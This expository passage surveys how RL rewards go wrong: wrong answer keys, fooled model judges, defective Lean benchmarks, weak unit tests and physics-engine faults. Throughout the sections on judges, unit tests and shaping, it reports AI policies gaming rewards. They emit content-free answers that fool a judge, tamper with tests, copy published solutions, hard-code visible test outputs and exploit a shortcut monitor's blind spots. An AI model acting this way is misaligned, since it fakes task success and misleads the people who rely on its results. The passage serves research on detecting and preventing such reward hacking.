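Even a perfect comparison can give the wrong reward if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined claims that models can learn well from data in which every key is wrong, and found that the data included correct keys. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were right, because the original keys were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. After Zhu and Kang removed these, the wrong keys clearly harmed training, and algorithm changes meant to tolerate them did no better than plain GRPO.

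Human annotators' errors had a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample from a task where the model translates questions into database queries. Training on such data lowered accuracy by 5 to 12% compared with training on a corrected version. Rechecking the answer keys was the only remedy that worked.

Developers increasingly use a model to generate both the questions and the answer keys, so the keys depend on an equivalence check too. Aggarwal and colleagues had a model answer each of their generated questions eight times and kept an answer as the key if at least five attempts agreed. To count agreement, they used the same model to check whether each pair of answers was equivalent. It sometimes marked one answer as equivalent to a second and the second as equivalent to a third, but the first as different from the third. They added a procedure to resolve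 these inconsistencies and discarded about a third of the questions. A majority vote can't remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time, so some of the remaining keys probably contain errors that similar models would repeat.

### Adding a model to the checker

Since rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, one remedy is to keep their acceptances and have a language model review their rejections. The model can only change a reward from 0 to 1, so this lowers the false negative rate but may raise the false positive rate.

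Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, for this purpose. It has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 159,000 examples, half of them right answers. Using it added 6% to the training time and raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one policy, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

Most of the first gain comes from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues had assembled from questions with hard-to-check answers. The score on it rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while scores on the other three changed by 1.2 points or less. Those three scores may understate the benefit, because a rule-based checker graded the answers and could have rejected correct ones in unusual forms. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

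Huang and colleagues tried the same arrangement with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had no special training as a checker. Among the answers Math-Verify had rejected, the model identified about half of the correct ones, and about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. Using it still raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, and increased training time by 25.7%.

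A much more accurate checker doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy. Chen and colleagues trained a family of models called xVerify that read the whole attempt and decide whether its answer matches the key. On their test set, most of these models were right about 97% of the time, compared with 66% for Math-Verify. Much of the difference comes from multiple-choice and other non-mathematical questions, but xVerify was also more accurate on maths, at about 95% compared with 87%. However, Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

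This is likely because a policy in training adapts to its checker's systematic false negatives, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, whereas a test set contains answers from many models in many styles. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to box their answers to pass Math-Verify. Once a policy does this, a checker that also accepts unboxed answers would correct few additional false negatives.

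Exact answer checks are harder to adapt when the answer has no standard form. Aggarwal and colleagues trained models on questions whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, and found that using a strong model as the checker was crucial. To compare checkers, they sampled 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only OpenAI's o3 model accepted. Human annotators agreed on 168 of the 200, and o3 matched their verdict on 94% of these.

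The same figures show that rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. The annotators judged 93 of the 168 answers wrong, and o3 made only about 10 mistakes, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. It is unclear how common such errors are, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose equal numbers of disagreements in each direction.

### Why model judges accept too much

Language models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its J is 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker on the same benchmark. One exception is the reward model that El Mansouri and colleagues measured, which erred mostly by rejecting right answers.

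Part of the explanation is that a rule-based checker accepts an answer only if it finds a match, so an answer it can't parse normally gets a 0. A *generative* judge has no such default. It reads the attempt as text and usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and Huang and colleagues argue that superficial features of the attempt can steer this reasoning. They also suggest that generative models learn accidental associations, such as between a confident style and a correct answer. A *discriminative* judge outputs only a verdict, so it has no written reasoning to steer, and its training concentrates on separating right answers from wrong ones.

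A policy can learn to exploit this weakness. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, and then used it to train a policy. After about 450 steps, the judge's reward rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. The policy had learned to give some answers that the judge accepted even though they had no mathematical content, and the policy's accuracy eventually collapsed. The table gives the best score from each run, so it doesn't show how far accuracy fell by the end.

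| Training questions | Rules only | Rules, then *general-verifier* | Rules, then the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (DeepScaleR) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Maths (Skywork-OR1) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The policy scored 36.4 on the science test before training, so training with the fine-tuned judge made it slightly worse. The middle column shows a generative judge trained by other researchers, which improved the results on all three datasets. When Huang and colleagues tested the judges directly with empty or misleading answers, this judge was also easy to fool, as was the original model before fine-tuning. The policies trained with them apparently never found answers that would fool them, but a more capable policy might.

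The discriminative judges were much harder to fool. The two xVerify models accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six main kinds of bad answer, while one generative judge accepted 77.9% of one kind. When an xVerify model reviewed the rejections in a training run, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy was still rising after 550 steps. This is a single run, but it supports Huang and colleagues' advice to prefer discriminative judges when rules aren't enough.

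### Checking a property, and checking a proof

For some tasks, a program can test the answer directly instead of comparing it with a key. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the policy must find counterexamples in group theory, ring theory and number theory, and a separate program for each theorem tests whether the proposed example works. A language model wrote these programs, so one of the paper's authors, who had graduate training, independently judged 177 of the policy's examples. The researchers traced no mistakes to a faulty program, but zero cases in 177 is still compatible with a true rate of such mistakes of up to about 1.7%.

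In the formal language Lean, people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the *kernel*, to check every step. The kernel accepts any valid proof, however unusual, and the grader doesn't need to extract a final answer or match notation. Apart from software bugs and proofs too long to check, the kernel is as reliable as any checker can be at determining whether a proof establishes the formal statement.

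But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of these collections, which contain about 10,000 problems in all. For 398 of the warnings, the checks proved that there was a defect. These totals count some problems several times because many versions overlap, and 208 of the proven defects come from one collection, ProverBench. The totals show that defects are widespread but don't give a reliable error rate.

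One defective exercise in linear algebra omits the condition that a space has finite dimension, which the theorem needs. Another statement includes the inequality to be proved but omits the second half of the problem, which is to determine when the two sides are equal. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero (so 2 − 3 = 0) and division by zero gives zero. In one combinatorics problem, the assumptions contradict each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could prove the statement without doing any combinatorics.

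Such defects can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two models that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Pass rates fell when they tested models on a corrected version of a collection that had contained statements weaker than intended. The automated prover Aristotle found a trivial proof of one of Paul Erdős's problems, which had been stated in a weaker form than Erdős meant. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof appeared.

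In group-relative training, a statement that is impossible to prove wastes computation but does little other harm, since every attempt gets a 0. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because if some attempts find the contradiction and others don't, the update rewards looking for contradictions instead of proving the theorem. That strategy would also earn reward on every other statement with the same defect.

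The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A common placeholder for missing proofs adds the unproved statement to Lean's list of accepted facts, so a prover can then cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that anyone using Lean as a reward update the software, reject proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions, and write open problems with a keyword that doesn't add them to the list.

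Using Lean to check ordinary maths answers requires a translation for every question, and the translation may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that works without an answer key. It translates the policy's most common answer into Lean and rewards that answer only if a proof succeeds. Its precision is 84.5%, well below the 99% that rule-based checkers reach with a key, but it trained policies about as well as answer keys did. In one comparison, the average score was 35.40 with this system and 35.56 with answer keys.

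## Unit tests as rewards

For programming tasks, the oracle usually runs the submitted code against *unit tests*, short programs that call the code with chosen inputs and check the results. Training needs thousands of tasks with tests, and developers take many of them from past changes to open-source projects.

### From a code change to a reward

On GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, users report problems as *issues*, and a programmer can resolve an issue with a proposed change called a *pull request*. Many pull requests contain both a fix and new tests for it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes how it turns them into training tasks for its Qwen language models:

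1. Split the pull request into a fix patch and a test patch. (A patch is a list of lines to add and remove.)
2. Restore the project to its state before the change, inside a container, an isolated environment with all the software the project needs.
3. Write a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail.
4. Apply the test patch alone and confirm that the script reports a fail. Then add the fix patch and confirm that it reports a pass. If either result is wrong, an AI agent repairs the script.

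The policy receives the issue and the old version of the project, but not the tests. It explores the files, edits them and submits its own patch, and the script's result becomes the reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after, so they detect patches that break something else.

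Running the programmer's original fix, called the *gold patch*, through the finished oracle is an easy way to find faults in the oracle. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), the researchers used their own rewritten evaluation program instead of the benchmark's. It failed the gold patch on 23 of 50 tasks, in some cases because it could not run the project's type of tests. A policy trained on such a task would earn a 0 on every attempt, however good.

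A task that passes this check has an attainable reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that some correct fixes may still not earn the reward, and some incorrect fixes may earn it.

### All the tests, or a share of them

The usual all-or-nothing rule gives no credit to partial solutions, while a reward for the share of tests passed does.

Suppose a task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 48 pass-to-pass tests. Seven of eight attempts leave every test result unchanged, and the eighth gets one of the two failing tests to pass. Under the all-or-nothing rule, all eight get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, seven attempts get 48/50 = 0.96 and the eighth gets 49/50 = 0.98. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, however small it is, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone complete success would get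 under the all-or-nothing rule.

This helps if the eighth attempt made real progress, but the attempt would earn the same reward if it had only special-cased that test's input. Rewarding the share of tests passed can also rank attempts badly. A patch that solves the issue but breaks three other tests earns 47/50 = 0.94, less than an empty patch. A designer can avoid this by counting only the fail-to-pass tests and giving no reward to a patch that breaks any of the others.

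Masud and colleagues describe other ways to make the feedback less sparse. One system adds a score for how closely the program's structure matches that of a reference program. Another scores the policy's reasoning but counts that score only if the program passes its tests. Masud and colleagues recommend keeping the test result as the main reward and using such scores only to supplement it.

### Why tests accept wrong programs

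Tests check a program on a few inputs and give no direct information about the rest. Suppose the task is to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Three tests check that it returns true for 2024, false for 2023 and true for 2000. This program passes all three:

`def is_leap(year): return year % 4 == 0`

The leap-year function returns true for every year divisible by 4. That is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

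The choice of inputs can matter more than the number of tests. The program is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so a hundred extra tests on randomly chosen years would miss the mistake 47% of the time, while a single test on 1900 would catch it.

Unlike an answer checker, which has to find a match, a test suite gives a reward of 1 unless a test fails, so code with a fault that no test covers can still earn the full reward. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

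Tests for whole projects have the same weakness. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes work that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries.

### Attacking the tests

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified accept a wrong patch. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the issue, its fail-to-pass tests and an excerpt of at most 30 lines from the gold patch, and asked for patches that would pass without solving the issue.

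To decide whether a patch that passed the tests was an exploit, Rajan compared its text with the gold patch, then ran both on 6 to 12 further inputs to see whether they behaved differently. The table gives the share of the 49 tasks in which at least one exploit passed the tests. The figures for the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Differs from the gold patch on some input | Differs on an input the issue describes |
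|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, so a single figure can't describe a benchmark. They also don't measure how often a policy in training would submit such patches, since a policy isn't asked to cheat and normally sees neither the tests nor the gold patch. The middle column may include valid alternative fixes, because two correct programs can differ on inputs that the issue doesn't mention. The last column is stricter. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

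Without the comparison with the gold patch, the first rate would have been 28.6%, because only the real fix had passed in three tasks. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the gold patch. If the fix is short, solving the issue may be the easiest way to pass the tests, though the model may also have memorised some fixes.

Rajan also examined patches that had already been used for training. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was fine-tuned on 5,016 recorded attempts, selected because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the gold patch, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from it on an input the issue described. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. When a second model's review is added, the share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both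 models must judge a fix wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. No person checked these verdicts.

Some of the wrong fixes checked for the test's inputs and returned hard-coded answers, and one removed security checks. The same method found that 5.4% of fixes were wrong in a second training set and 2.3% in a third.

### Repairing weak tests

Having a model write more tests can replace false positives with false negatives. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch, for reasons that included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted the documented behaviour.

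Rajan's repair procedure therefore discards any test that the gold patch fails. A language model then judges whether each remaining test blocks the exploit, but its judgments were also unreliable. Across all the runs, including one without the gold-patch check, the model judged that a test worked in 61 cases that execution could settle, and the model was right in 31 of them. In the run without the check, the model judged 7 of 8 tasks repaired, and execution confirmed one.

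Running every new test on both the gold patch and the exploit makes this judgment unnecessary. Rajan required this and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in the SWE-agent-LM data.

A test that passes on the gold patch may still reject other correct fixes, for example because it requires the exact wording of a message. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran their new tests on other passing patches, and kept a test only if every patch it rejected was identified as wrong.

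### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject correct work. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had people screen out tasks with major problems, including unfair tests. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, OpenAI later reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 138 tasks were selected for being hard, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark.

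OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI also audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated review judged 27.4% of them broken, and human annotators judged 34.1% broken. Not all of the broken tasks have tests that reject correct work; some were too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The benchmark's maintainers then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes. Rajan's attacker still found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

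OpenAI's findings are compatible with Rajan's, because the same tests can be too strict about one detail and miss another. A programmer writes tests to protect a particular fix, so the tests may require a function name or a message that isn't in the issue. They may also miss mistakes that the programmer had no reason to expect.

Zhang and colleagues checked SWE-Gym, a widely used training set, for tests that reject correct fixes and tests that accept wrong ones. Two language models examined each condition in the fail-to-pass tests. If either suspected that a condition was unfair, they wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a fix the models considered reasonable. In a sample of the audited tasks, 26% of the different passing patches were wrong by a conservative rule, and another 37% were uncertain.

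The unfair tests were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had an unfair test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When a model never solves a task, the cause may therefore be the tests more than the model's ability.

However, a group in which all attempts fail has no effect on training, so removing unsolved tasks doesn't remove the harmful errors. Those are in tasks where some attempts pass. In one such task, the issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the warning's wording, but the tests required the original programmer's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording, so GRPO rewarded guessing the sentence.

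Zhang and colleagues then trained the 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks. They matched the original and audited sets for difficulty and did each training run three times. The scores are the percentages of held-out tasks the model solved.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with unsolved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
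| Audited for unfair tests | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks gave better results on both benchmarks. Results from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two than any run on original tasks. Replacing the unsolved tasks produced more groups with mixed rewards but no clear benefit.

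The Qwen Team used a filter that needs fewer resources. A language-model agent explores each task's container and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Judging the tests was harder, and the agent's best version reached 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

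### Shortcuts that the tests cannot detect

Tests check the final state of the code, so they can't detect how the policy arrived at it. An agent that can run commands may alter the tests or find the published solution instead of working one out. The Qwen Team removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it, then reviewed its policy's attempts for behaviour that might indicate a shortcut.

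Most such behaviour didn't help. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation program passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, so training would reinforce them even though they made up only 4.3% of attempts.

The team therefore added a monitor that examines the record of each attempt, including its commands, network access and edits. If the record matches a known shortcut pattern, a penalty lowers the reward. After each stage of training, an agent reviews new attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the list of known patterns, in line with the team's view that a checker has to evolve with the policy.

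On average over three benchmarks, the policy trained without the monitor passed the tests but triggered the monitor on 28.57% of tasks. Training with the monitor reduced this to 0.56% and raised the share of tasks passed without triggering the monitor from 40.22% to 60.53%.

These figures depend on the monitor's definition of a shortcut, because the same monitor that penalised the policy also classified its attempts afterwards. A policy that had learned shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise would appear to use none. The pass rate for both kinds of pass combined fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone looking only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the policy worse.

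### When leaky tests do little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether weak tests harm training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing its main hypotheses and analyses before the results existed. The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward for one and the additional tests for the other, and repeated this with five random seeds.

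The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out problems, the model trained with the additional tests was only 0.20 points better, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed at about 15% throughout. In longer runs with two other small models, this share did not appear to grow over 800 steps.

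Some of these programs were acceptable, and the additional tests were faulty. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases from the first model and classified 48% as wrong. The policy was therefore being rewarded for incorrect programs, but it wasn't learning to produce more of them.

This is compatible with the Qwen Team's results, because the two policies had different opportunities to exploit the reward. On MBPP, each false positive is a wrong program specific to one problem, so learning to treat every fourth year as a leap year doesn't help the policy pass tests about sorting. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and the 55 wrong programs from the most affected problem were all different, so the policy had not learned a single trick. Looking up a published solution is an exploitable error because it can work on any task taken from a public project.

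The studies also count different things as failures. The Qwen Team intended to reward solving the problem, so a solution copied from the internet is a false positive even if the code is correct. The additional MBPP tests would have accepted such a copy, but a small model writing a single function had no way to look one up.

In the SWE-Gym experiment, which used larger tasks, the extra tests in the last row of its table caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, but adding them made no detectable difference to the held-out scores. The policy trained with these tests passed them barely more often than the policy trained without them. This suggests that ordinary gaps in tests may do limited harm in real projects too. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so we can't tell from the scores whether training with the extra tests made the policy write fewer of them. Zhang and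 colleagues cite a concurrent study that found a benefit from stronger tests, in single runs on many more tasks.

A designer can find the weakest tests before training. Zhang's MBPP study drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count closely predicted which problems' tests would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half the false positives.

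### Rewarding a model for writing tests

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write the tests. The reward then has to measure how good a test suite is. One measure is *coverage*, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. But a test can run a line without checking its result.

*Mutation testing* measures whether the tests detect mistakes. A program makes small changes to a correct reference solution and runs the tests on each faulty version, called a mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. For example, a mutant of a leap-year function might omit the rule for century years. The three tests above would not detect this mistake, but a test on 1900 would.

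The main part of the reward in *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) is 0.2 times the share of tests that the reference solution passes, plus 0.8 times the mutation score. If the reference solution passes four of five tests and the suite catches 12 of 20 mutants, this part is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64.

Rewarding mutation score alone would give the model little reason to keep the suite short. A suite therefore earns a bonus only if no other suite in its group beats it on mutation score or size while at least matching it on the other. The method also gives more credit to the tokens of tests that catch mutants the earlier tests missed. On one benchmark, the trained model caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests, compared with 31.3% and 4.7 tests for the strongest earlier reinforcement learning method.

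Mutants are artificial, so their bugs may differ from the mistakes a policy makes. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model to write both programs and tests, so that the tests target its current mistakes. In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution passes it. In the second, an incorrect program the model recently wrote must also fail the test. Starting with the second stage would give a weak model almost no rewards, because it rarely writes a test that meets both conditions.

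The larger of the two models, with 7 billion parameters, solved an average of 21.5% of problems across two benchmarks before this training and 30.6% on its first attempt afterward. The average rose to about 47% when the model wrote many programs and chose among them using both its own tests and the public ones.

The new tests don't affect the reward for writing programs, which still comes from the dataset's own tests. Those tests also determine which programs count as wrong in the second stage. A faulty program that passes all of them therefore never becomes a target, so the tester isn't trained directly on the false positives that matter most for the reward.

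### When richer tests backfire

The tests in these experiments were hidden from the policy, but programmers often let a coding agent see the tests and work until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) studied this with 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each visible test checks one feature of the specification. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

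All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gaps between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately, and the features failed when a hidden test combined them.

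One agent cheated on the task of writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, scoring 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure selected versions by their visible score, so it chose the fake. In GRPO, a reward for the share of visible tests passed would also rank the fake above the real compiler.

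Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combined features and kept the hidden tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, hardly changed on several other tasks, and rose by 25 points on the compiler task. They attribute the rise to the agent's struggle to satisfy conflicting demands on tightly connected code.

They argue that richer tests help an agent that could already combine the features but had no incentive to do so. If the agent can't combine them, more tests may encourage it to patch individual cases. The agents searched for a passing program while the underlying model stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the richer tests would eventually teach the missing ability.

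## Physical simulators as rewards

When the policy controls a robot, the oracle usually runs a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, whereas unit tests run the actual program that the policy wrote. The reward can then be wrong even if its formula expresses exactly what the designer wants, because the simulated motion it scores might not happen in the real world.

### What a physics engine computes

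A physics engine tracks a *state*. For a robot, this is the position and orientation of its body, the angle of every joint, and how fast each of these is changing. The engine advances the state in time steps, often of a few milliseconds. At each step, it detects which objects are touching, computes the contact forces between them, and combines these with gravity and the motor torques to update the state (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023, *Contact Models in Robotics*).

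The update is called *numerical integration*. In a simple scheme, the engine multiplies the acceleration by the time step to get the change in velocity, then multiplies the new velocity by the time step to get the change in position. This treats the velocity as constant within each step, which is slightly wrong for anything that accelerates. Without air resistance, a dropped ball falls 78.5 cm in 0.4 seconds. The scheme gives 80.4 cm with steps of 10 milliseconds and 78.7 cm with steps of 1 millisecond.

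Contact is harder to compute. Rigid surfaces can push each other apart but can't pull, and they push only while they touch. Friction can't exceed the force pressing the surfaces together times the friction coefficient, and when the surfaces slide, it acts directly against the sliding. Whether a robot's foot sticks, slides or lifts off also depends on the forces at its other feet, so the engine has to solve for all the contacts together. It is difficult to satisfy all these laws exactly, and Le Lidec and colleagues show that the common engines relax at least one of them.

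| Engine | Simplification | Effect on a sliding object |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Drake | Contact forces can act across a small gap during sliding | It hovers or bounces slightly |
| Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | The limit on friction is higher in some directions than in others | It drifts sideways |
| RaiSim | Friction need not act directly against the sliding | It loses too little energy |

The gap in the first row equals the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a step of 4 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the gap is 2 millimetres. MuJoCo also makes contacts slightly soft, so a resting object sinks a little into the floor. Le Lidec and colleagues consider this softness a numerical trick with no physical purpose.

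These simplifications matter much more for some tasks than for others. Le Lidec and colleagues used the same controller to walk a simulated four-legged robot under several contact models. The robot's speed was almost the same under all of them on flat ground with good grip, but clearly different on bumpy, slippery ground. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, describes grasping as more demanding than walking. A hand makes many lasting contacts at once, all close to slipping, with an object much lighter than itself.

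### Where the errors come from

Simulated motion can differ from real motion because of the time step, missing physics, wrong parameters or software faults.

Too large a time step can completely change a simulation's outcome. Abuelsamen describes a 2015 comparison of four engines in which a simulated robot hand held a capsule, and the researchers looked for the largest step at which it kept its grip. That step differed by a factor of 500 across the engines, from milliseconds to tens of microseconds. MuJoCo worked with the largest steps, but its own developers ran the comparison, and they used only simple shapes.

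Missing physics is harder to identify because the simulator has no setting for it. The developers of one robot-learning toolkit attributed a cheap robot hand's failures to its parts bending, which a rigid-body model leaves out. Abuelsamen points out that they didn't measure this.

The effect of wrong parameters is clearer. In one study that Abuelsamen cites, researchers fitted a simulator to a real robot several times, with varying accuracy. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 real grasp attempts with the most accurate version and in none of 10 with the least accurate.

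Software faults can look like the policy's mistakes. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates robot benchmarks in which correctly placed objects sometimes shot out of their containers. In one case, a can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second just after a robot released it inside a basket, though no part of the robot was touching the can.

They traced the fault to a fixed threshold in version 5.3.1 of PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. Because of this threshold, the engine mishandled small pieces of thin wall and detected an overlap of about 2 cm between objects that weren't touching. It then removed the whole overlap in a single step, which threw the can out.

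In 40 of one robot policy's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, the physics engine had ejected an object by separating it from another too fast. Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with a limit on how fast the engine could separate objects, and 21 of the 40 attempts passed. The fault may also have caused false positives, since an ejected can sometimes landed back in the basket. Of 19 successful attempts with an ejection, 10 failed in the replay. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. The simulated ranking of five policies then also matched their ranking on a real robot, which it had not with the original engine.

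### Reading a reward from the state

The reward is a formula applied to the simulated state. It usually combines a *task term*, which measures the behaviour the designer wants, with *shaping terms*, which guide the policy towards that behaviour or discourage side effects. Suppose a four-legged robot should walk forward at 1 metre per second. The table shows the reward for one moment of walking at 0.8 metres per second and one of standing still, with weights chosen for illustration.

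| Term | Formula | Walking | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: match the target speed | exp(−4 × (speed − 1)²) | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| Shaping: avoid bouncing | −2 × (vertical speed)² | −0.020 | 0 |
| Shaping: save effort | −0.0001 × sum of squared joint torques | −0.120 | −0.030 |
| Total | | 0.712 | −0.012 |

If the weight on effort were ten times larger, walking would score −0.368 and standing −0.282, so the policy would score higher by not moving. Abuelsamen reports a similar problem in a system that trained a robot hand to rotate objects. When one of the reward's penalties was in place from the start, the policy learned only to hold the object still, so the developers started that penalty's weight at zero and increased it gradually.

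A formula can also leave out part of what the designer wants. No term in the table covers the legs, so a robot that pulls itself along with its front legs could score as well as one that walks. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should trot but drags its hind legs and still earns a high reward for moving forward. Abuelsamen found that the rewards in 21 methods for turning an object in a robot hand had between one and ten terms, and that none penalised the policy when the simulated fingers sank into the object, which real fingers can't do.

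### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewards for intermediate progress speed up learning but can create new ways to earn reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results, describes agents that were rewarded for damaging enemies in the game StarCraft II. Some enemies had shields that regenerated, and the agents let these shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the enemies off.

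In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that *potential-based shaping* avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number such as 0.99 by which the training algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

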